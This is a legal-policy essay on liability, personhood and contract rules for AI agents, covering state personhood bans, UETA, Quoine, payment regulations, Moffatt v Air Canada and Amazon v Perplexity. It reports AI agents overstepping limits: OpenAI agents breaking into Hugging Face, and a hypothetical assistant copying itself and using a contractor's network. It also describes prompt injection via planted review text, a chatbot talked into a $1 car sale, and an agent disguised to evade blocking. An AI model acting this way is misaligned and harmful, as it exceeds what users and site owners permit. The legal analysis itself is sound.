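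Arbel, Salib and Goldstein make a similar case for more ordinary agents. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. That would be absurd, because the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to kill, whereas Walmart can't watch all its staff all the time. They think users of AI agents are in much the same position as Walmart, because someone who had to check an agent's every decision might as well do the job himself.

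However, a developer can change an agent's goals by retraining it, which Walmart can't do to an employee. Where retraining works, it is cheaper than a lawsuit and more certain to change what the agent does. Direct sanctions would matter most for agents that nobody can correct, such as one that keeps running on rented computers after its owner has died or disappeared. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, makes this distinction when discussing a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim can sue OpenAI, but would have nobody to sue if the agent had no owner. Unfortunately, ownerless agents are also the least likely to have registered themselves and put their savings where a court can reach them.

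### Who pays the other 99%?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017) that legal personhood would shield the humans behind an AI system. Suppose an agent with legal personhood holds $100,000 and causes $10 million of harm. A victim who sues the agent and wins can collect only $100,000 from it, and bears the other $9.9 million unless someone else must pay.

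The shield would also make accidents more likely. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1% a year, and a safeguard costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. The accident costs $100,000 a year on average (1% of $10 million), so the safeguard is well worth buying. But if the owner can lose only the $100,000 he put into the agent, the accident costs him an average of $1,000 a year, so he will not buy the safeguard.

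Bryson, Diamantis and Grant give a real example of creditors left unpaid in this way. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to prop up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. English courts held that the creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

Ordinary companies have limited liability too, and the law accepts the consequences because people invest more when they can't lose their homes. But there is reason to think limited liability would work out worse with AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. A business with $10 million could divide its work among 100 agents, each a separate legal person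 with $100,000. If one agent did $10 million of damage, the victim could collect only $100,000, and the other 99 agents would keep the remaining $9.9 million. Zucca concludes that requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital becomes ineffective, because owners can keep splitting the business into more entities.

The second difficulty Zucca raises is that many agents run on the same model, so a single defect could make 100 agents fail at once. Pooling the risk does little good in that case, whereas an insurer that covers 100 bakeries can count on them not all burning down in the same week. The developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca thinks current law makes developers bear only a small part of the harm that defects in their models cause.

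*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* finds a partial remedy in Roman law. A Roman master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and creditors could claim against the fund. The modern version would be an account or insurance policy that an agent must have before it can operate, which would guarantee victims some compensation. But the *peculium* also shielded the master by capping his liability at the value of the fund.

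Personhood doesn't have to shield anyone from liability, however. A statute could make the agent liable and leave its user, deployer and developer as liable as before. The victim could then sue the agent too, though in the example it could pay only 1% of the loss. That hardly seems worth the trouble as a way to compensate people. The better argument for making the agent liable is that it might act more carefully if it had assets to lose, but this works only if the court takes them from the agent that did the harm.

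### Which AI would be the defendant?

If the Hong Kong shopkeeper whose account was mistakenly frozen by a bank's AI agent could sue the AI itself, she would first have to say what she was suing.

She might choose the model's weights, the file of numbers that a developer produces by training. But the same file serves everyone else who uses the model, so an order to delete it would punish people who had no part in her dispute. The weights may also behave quite differently under another business's instructions. She could choose the copy that was running when her account froze, but it may have shut down a moment later. The conversation is perhaps closer to what did the harm, since it contains the instructions and notes that led to the freeze. But it is text that another copy, or even another model, could continue. She might also choose the product, which has a name and stays on sale for years.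 But the developer may change the model inside it several times, and suing a brand name is close to suing the company that owns it.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that if developers combine two AI systems into one, it is unclear which system's debts survive. An AI system also lacks the single body and the lifetime of relationships that make it hard for people to escape their debts by becoming someone else.

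This issue has already come up in practice. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the law let Hugging Face sue the AI, there might be 700 defendants or one. The number makes little practical difference today because all 700 agents belonged to OpenAI.

Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how much worse the problem could get when the agents belong to different people. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small free models. Three months later the FBI comes to his home because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, every surviving system reports that it followed its instructions, and the one that approved the change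 can't be traced to anyone.

"Thin" identification connects each of an AI system's actions to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out an AI agent with lasting goals of its own, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change. Holding only humans liable still requires thin identification.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It would act through a secure digital certificate. The AI manager holding the certificate could pass limited powers to other AI systems, and a contract made without the certificate would not bind the A-corp. Because the A-corp holds the money and computing power its managers need, they would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that share their goals. A-corps whose managers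 chose badly would run out of resources and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents that avoid breaking the law because damages are expensive.

This ingenious scheme avoids having to decide in advance which copy is "the" AI. It works best for contracts and purchases, where the other side can insist on seeing the certificate, but an AI system can break into a computer without showing one. If an A-corp's managers wanted a break-in, they could use an AI system with no certificate and no visible connection to them. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and propose using access to computing power and US markets to force AI systems into the scheme. This requires governments that can control who runs AI systems and where, and such governments might already be able to find the humans behind them.

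In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject "machine corporations" of any kind and want natural persons to stay in control of companies. They think AI personhood would be disastrous, partly because it could cause people to lose control of AI.

### The states that have ruled it out

Scholars disagree about whether to make AI systems legal persons, but some US states have prohibited it. AI Frontiers counts 12 states with bills to do so since 2022 and four where the bills became law: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

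Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. It expressly preserves the personhood of companies. The sponsor was mainly concerned about campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and AI was almost an afterthought. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred all governmental entities, including courts and lawmakers, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, asks a Utah court to strike down the law as vague and unconstitutional. The law also denies personhood to animals. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating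 AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

North Dakota's law is milder than the others. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, enacted in 2023, only excludes AI from the state code's definition of "person". Liebman notes that legislators removed an earlier prohibition on granting personhood, and doesn't count the result as a ban, though AI Frontiers does. Tennessee did the same in April 2026, when it excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from its code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's summary. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors had cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots standing for election.

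Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April and no sign that it became law. The Regulatory Review still listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June, but they have probably lapsed because regular sessions in those states normally end by early summer. Wisconsin's bill, which would also have barred AI systems from marrying, did not become law.

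Ohio's House Bill 469 goes furthest. It would prevent AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, and would make users liable (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). But Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

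These laws change almost nothing for now, because no US court treats an AI system as a person. Their main effect is to stop a judge from being the first to do so. The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question permanently and include no expiry date. The claim of permanence seems overstated, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though finding the votes may be hard, as it is for most laws.

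Many sponsors of bans on AI personhood want to stop companies from blaming their software. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the Ohio bill as, in effect, meant to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". A personhood ban is an indirect way to do this, because it removes one possible defendant but doesn't by itself make anyone else liable. The airline that blamed its chatbot lost without such a law. California's statute bars the excuse directly, without mentioning personhood.

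The enacted bans may also miss the most likely way for an AI system to have property. AI Frontiers notes that they don't settle whether an AI system, which isn't a legal person, can run a company, which is one. That leaves room in Idaho or Utah for a company like Bayern's. Ohio's bill would partly close this gap by barring AI systems from leadership positions.

### Duties without rights

In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, the other half of legal personhood. An agent would serve its user only within the law and refuse illegal tasks, as a decent employee would. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys its user regardless of the law. They would start with high-stakes uses, especially in government, and with the most important laws, such as core parts of criminal and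 constitutional law.

O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code rule by rule, the approach earlier scholars had imagined, because current models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

Under such a duty, Alice's agent would have had to leave the cloud service alone even if she had woken up and told it to go ahead. Many existing offences require a guilty state of mind, so when an agent does something that would be a crime for a person, there may be nobody who has committed a crime. Applying the law to the agent's own conduct would also let a court or regulator at least say that the agent had broken a rule.

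But an agent that owns no property can't pay damages when it breaches its duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce those duties through the people who build and use agents. A regulator might bar a government department from using an agent until tests showed that it reliably obeyed the law, or a court might hold a developer liable for releasing one that didn't. The agent's duty then works as a standard for judging the product, somewhat like Floridi and Sanders's thresholds for good and evil machines. This avoids most of the identification problem, because it doesn't matter which copy broke the rule if the developer is liable for all of them. It also doesn't create a separate legal person to which the developer could shift liability.

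Deciding which laws the agent should obey is harder. Laws conflict across borders, and lawyers disagree about what many of them require. An agent that refused every legally doubtful task would be useless for a lot of honest work. People also break minor laws for good reasons, such as speeding to a hospital, and few would want an agent that never could. Limiting the duty to serious crimes and constitutional rights avoids some of these problems but leaves out most of the contract disputes and careless mistakes that agents are likely to cause.

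The state bans could hinder even this modest proposal. Utah defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. A court might decide that the ban covers only the full set of rights and obligations, which would allow a single duty, or that it forbids placing any obligation on an AI system. A legislature that wanted law-following agents could avoid this dispute by requiring developers to build them, since a developer is already a legal person, has money and can be located.

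## Is a user or company bound by what its agent buys or says?

Most disputes about AI agents will probably be about ordinary purchases and statements. Contract law has dealt with machines for decades, and it doesn't require a human to look at each deal. In a 1971 English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the machine's owner makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 an English court extended the idea to software. Insurers had agreed in advance which risks a program could accept and on what terms, so they had to honour the policies it issued, even if they didn't yet know about them. The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment on automated trading, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), draws on both cases.

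In the United States, the E-SIGN Act's rule on electronic agents easily covers an AI agent that orders groceries while its user sleeps. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, whether a program counts as an electronic agent depends on whether an individual reviews the action "at the time of the action or response". If the agent instead stops for the user to approve the order, she has reviewed it and is bound by the contract in the ordinary way.

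The U.S. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* requires an agent's action to be legally attributable to the person to be bound, but it has no test for deciding when it is.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model state law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, has more detailed rules. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low.

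The comments justify this by treating the electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and holding whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. But the drafters thought programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, so they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

UETA has a rule for mistakes that protects people more from their own errors than from their agents' errors. Suppose a man means to order 100 widgets but types 1,000 into a shop's automated system, which gives him no chance to correct the mistake. He can cancel the order if he tells the shop promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the widgets, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid such cancellations by showing customers a confirmation screen.

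This rule doesn't apply if the man's own AI agent enters 1,000. The comments treat that as a system error and generally leave it to the ordinary law of mistake. The rule probably doesn't help him if he typed 1,000 to his own agent, because it covers only slips made in dealing with someone else's agent. A confirmation screen also gives little protection if the agent clicks through it.

### Borrowing the rules for human agents

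Lawyers could instead apply the rules for human agents, who have actual authority to do whatever the principal has told or implicitly allowed them to do. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a command or permission setting could show that an AI agent has express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets the agent do one kind of task may have given it implied authority.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed. The belief has to come from something the principal said or did, so an agent's own assurance that it may spend $8,000 isn't enough. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly keeping its benefits.

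These rules apply to software only by analogy, since a program can't agree to act for anyone. The analogy also fails when an agent exceeds its authority. If a human agent does this and the principal isn't bound by the deal, the seller can usually sue the agent for having implied that he had authority. A seller can't sue a program, so either the seller or the user has to bear the loss unless someone else is liable.

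Whether a user is bound by her AI agent's order can depend on whether the agent is treated as a tool or as a human agent. A tool's order is the user's own, whatever she asked for, and she needs the law of mistake to get out of it. If the AI is treated as a human agent, she is bound only if she authorised the order, seemed to authorise it, or later ratified it. Apparent authority is hard to apply to a browser agent that uses her account, because the shop may not know an agent is involved and so may have no belief about its authority. The shop would probably argue that she chose to let orders go out in her own name. Frankfurt Kurnit considers these questions unsettled.

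### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, so it is hard to apply when the other side was a program. *Quoine* is a leading case. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency automatically on an exchange run by Quoine, using software that set its prices from other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to set a price.

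On 13 April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which normally supplied most of the orders. Six days later, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. This was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

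Quoine argued that the customers believed they were paying roughly the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known they were mistaken. No human on either side knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and at anything he or the people running it learned before the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They found no mistake about the terms of the contracts and nothing unconscionable in his conduct, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

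One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who saw these prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should allow the trades to be undone.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. If a shop sells through a language-model agent, there may be no programmer who thought about the price of a particular item. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case.

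The natural choice is to consider what the agent's operator knew, but this could reward a shop for not checking what its agent does. Suppose the agent notes that an order is probably a mistake and ships the goods anyway. If nobody at the shop reads the note, a court that considers only human knowledge would find that the shop didn't know about the mistake. *Quoine* partly addresses this, since Singapore's courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A shop that turned off its alerts to avoid seeing obvious errors might lose, but one that was merely inattentive might not.

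### Four cartridges or four hundred

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells her agent to buy 4 ink cartridges, which cost $20 each. It buys 400, and the bill is $8,000 instead of $80.

If the agent misread her message, the shop has done nothing wrong, and UETA's rule for human slips doesn't help her. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American contract law, she could undo the purchase for a serious mistake only if she didn't bear the risk of it. She would also have to show that the shop caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that holding her to the deal would be unconscionable. A court might well decide that people who use software to shop bear the risk that it will buy too much.

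Her best argument is the size of the order. Households don't normally buy 400 cartridges, and a human clerk would probably have called to check. Under the American test, she need only show that the shop had reason to know, which is easier than showing that it actually knew. If a court treated the software like a human agent, she could also argue that she had authorised only 4. Either way, she should return the cartridges quickly, since using or reselling them would look like ratification.

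In the UK or the EU, she could usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it would hardly matter who was at fault. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to do this, though many shops accept returns.

Her case would be much stronger if the shop's page had misled the agent, because the shop would then have helped cause the mistake. For example, the page might have sold cartons of 100 for $2,000 under the heading "ink cartridge" and shown the quantity only in a photograph, so the agent ordered 4 cartons when she had asked for 4 cartridges. The shop could reply that the price would have warned any human buyer. A court would then have to decide whether the test is what would mislead a reasonable person or what would mislead a reasonably good agent.

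The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to write web pages that influence agents, and thinks it may be difficult to tell legitimate persuasion from improper interference. A description that emphasises low prices is advertising, while hidden text telling every agent to order hundreds of an item looks more like fraud.

In a hijacking, an attacker might plant text in a product review that makes the agent order 400 cartridges and send them to his address. If the shop planted the text, it can't enforce a purchase it obtained by fraud. If a stranger did, both the user and the shop are innocent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows a person to challenge attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery, so the user could argue that the order was the attacker's act.

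The shop would reply that the order wasn't forged, because her own agent placed it through her account. A con man could trick an employee into doing the same, and employers generally have to honour orders placed by staff who had authority to buy. If the shop had no warning, this is probably the stronger argument, because she chose the agent and gave it access. She could try to recover her loss from the attacker, if she can find him, or from the developer.

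### Getting the money back from the bank

Whether the woman owes the shop is separate from whether her bank must refund her. The bank may have to refund the payment even if the shop can still sue her for the price, or may owe her nothing even if the shop has to take the goods back.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, makes the consumer "fully liable" if, for example, a relative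 or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed.

An AI agent may not count as such a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for most of these rules, limits "person" to human beings and organisations in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. On that reading, the exception wouldn't apply to the woman's agent, which seems to help her. But the agent also couldn't make an unauthorised transfer, because that has to come from "a person other than the consumer". The bank would say that she made the payment herself, using a tool.

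The bank could instead argue that the person was the developer, an organisation that runs the agent on its own computers and received access from her, in which case the exception would apply. When an agent simply misreads a request, she probably bears the loss under either interpretation.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats this question as largely settled. It says customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what that party does with them, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says only that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that purchases by AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability. Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants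 fight payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

The woman has a better claim if an attacker hijacked her agent. The attacker is a person, she never gave him access, and she gets no benefit from goods sent to his address. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a thief started it with login details he obtained by fraud. In a prompt injection, however, the attacker may never obtain the login. He steers software that already has it, so the bank could still argue that the payment came from someone she trusted with access.

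Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the uncertainty about authority applies to them too. The Consumer Bankers Association adds that the card networks voluntarily waive cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments and provide further ways to dispute a charge. It worries that agents may move payments to cheaper systems, such as cryptocurrency-based ones, that lack these protections.

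In the UK and the EU, the rules start from whether the customer consented to the payment:

| Type of payment | What the customer normally has to bear | Usual limit on the customer's loss from other payments |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Payments by someone she gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop | $50 if she quickly reports a lost or stolen card, more if she delays |
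| US credit card | Payments by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority | $50 |
| UK card or bank transfer | Payments she consented to, and losses caused by her fraud or gross negligence | £35 |
| EU card or bank transfer | The same as in the UK | €50 |

A customer has to consent to a payment in the form that she and her bank agreed on. If she saved her card with an agent and approved its use for shopping, the bank may say that she consented to every payment the agent made. She would answer that she consented only to buying 4 cartridges.

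If she didn't consent, the bank must refund her unless it can prove fraud or gross negligence, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. The EU's payment services directive of 2015 gives the example of keeping a security code next to the card where others can easily read it. Using a well-known agent as its developer recommends hardly seems that careless, though pasting a bank password into a chat with an unknown agent might be.

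UK banks must also refund up to £85,000 to many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. This scheme too has an exception for gross negligence. It is designed for people who are deceived, and it isn't clear that a customer qualifies if only her agent was deceived.

### What developers' terms leave to the user

If neither the shop nor the bank pays, the user may try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms of service usually make this difficult. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 made users responsible for the actions its products took in response to their prompts. OpenAI's general consumer terms that year limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of an $8,000 bill.

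These terms are between the user and the developer, so they don't determine whether the shop can enforce the order. A court may also refuse to apply an unfair term against a consumer, and consumers can get this result more easily in the UK and the EU than in most of the United States.

Businesses have more room to negotiate. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a deployer can ask its supplier to cover losses from an agent's unauthorised acts, and the supplier may insist in return that a human approve certain steps. The deployer's customers aren't parties to that agreement.

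### When a company's machine misinforms the public

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow passengers to apply after travelling. He bought his tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

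In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

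The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is based on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. The tribunal made the airline pay for careless information but did not decide that the chatbot could change the terms of a ticket. A customer trying to enforce a chatbot's promise as a contract could argue that the company gave the chatbot apparent authority by putting it on its website to answer customers.

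That argument works only if the other party reasonably believed the company had authorised the deal. In December 2023 a man instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with anything he wrote, and it accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. He didn't get the car, and he would have struggled in court because he knew the dealer hadn't meant to authorise such a sale.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling extends the reasoning beyond a company's customers, because such a summary can harm people who have never dealt with Google. The Canadian fiddler Ashley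 MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

Schneier, a security expert and writer, agrees with the ruling because a summary rewrites other people's words, while an ordinary search result points to them. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. His figure must be too high, since it assumes that every search produces a summary. But even if the true number is a small fraction of that, people could not check each summary before it appears.

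### A duty of loyalty to the user

An agent may also serve its own user badly, for instance by buying cartridges from a more expensive shop because it pays the agent's developer a commission. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and deployers currently don't have to disclose such conflicts of interest, and recommends that they owe consumers a duty of loyalty.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed something similar on 21 July 2026, when he introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). Users could choose agents to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and the platforms would have to give those agents access on fair terms. The agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Warner,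 2026).

Warner's June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the duties. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records the user could ask to see. It could pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's specific permission. No contract, terms of service or consent form could waive these duties.

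Warner's draft places the duties on the software but relies on the agent's provider to meet them. The provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. A provider with a "pattern or practice" of violations could lose its registration. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. In CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Warner calls for agents to be "accountable to the people they serve", but his draft would penalize the provider.

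The duty to follow directions would clearly cover an agent that bought 400 cartridges instead of 4. The FTC would have a reason to act if such errors kept happening, but the duty wouldn't cancel the order. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent binds its user, or who bears the loss from an error or a prompt injection.

The bill was in the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he also warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. The bill is written for agents that enter platforms through their own interface, with their own security checks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't deal with agents that control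 a user's browser and act on a website as the user.

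## When an agent uses a person's login, who has entered the website?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on agents that act inside a user's own browser and account. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a browser called Comet that works much like Chrome but includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. The Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal law written against hackers, seeking to keep the Assistant off its site.

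Amazon says that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later restarted it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. It also blocked the agent for a while. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a string that identified the agent, which Amazon could have used to block it.

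### Going in and having permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. It also covers people who exceed the permission they have. The act applies to almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Accessing a computer means entering it, whether or not the person has authorization, or permission, to do so. In the same way, a guest who wanders into a hotel's kitchen has entered it whether or not the staff allow it. A court therefore has to decide who entered the computer, and then whether that person had permission.

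In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. A police sergeant had broken his department's rules by looking up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It warned that the opposite reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Court did not decide whether a website's written rules can count as gates, or only technical barriers such as passwords.

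### Two permissions

Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. This is a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if, among other things, the claimant is likely to win. Chesney accepted that the Assistant entered accounts with their owners' permission, but held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together in one place. Its users had given it access to their Facebook accounts, and it kept using the accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. If the bank bans him, having the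 friend's key doesn't entitle him to return.

On this view, the borrower needs more than a borrowed login. The Ninth Circuit put Chesney's order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Perplexity's agent could therefore keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

### Whose computer contacts Amazon

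Suppose a customer tells the Assistant to buy toilet paper. Comet, running on her own computer, requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to click a link. The Assistant carries this out in the browser, which then requests another page from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

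The appeal judges took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found it consistent with how Amazon and Perplexity described the system.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person or a company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not mean it had entered them. Since Perplexity probably hadn't, the judges did not have to decide whether it had permission.

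The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook, and had spent most of its analysis on permission. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was illegally accessing Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping tool.

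Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't show whose tool it was, since the customer set the goal while Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that the challenge is to determine which person did the accessing. The judges' answer depends heavily on which computer made the connection, but that can't be the whole test. A criminal who steers a hijacked laptop into a bank's network has surely entered the bank's computers, even though only the laptop connects to them. The judges left room for such cases by not deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might gain entry through its control of the agent. The obvious difference between Comet and the hijacked laptop is that Comet's user asked for the shopping.

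The judges' reasoning is weaker for California's computer crime law, which Amazon also invoked. That law covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and the instructions from Perplexity's servers seem to help cause each request the browser sends. The judges said the customer is the one who causes the access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but regards the California law as the broader of the two laws.

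### Security, disguise and choice

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes the company calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless".

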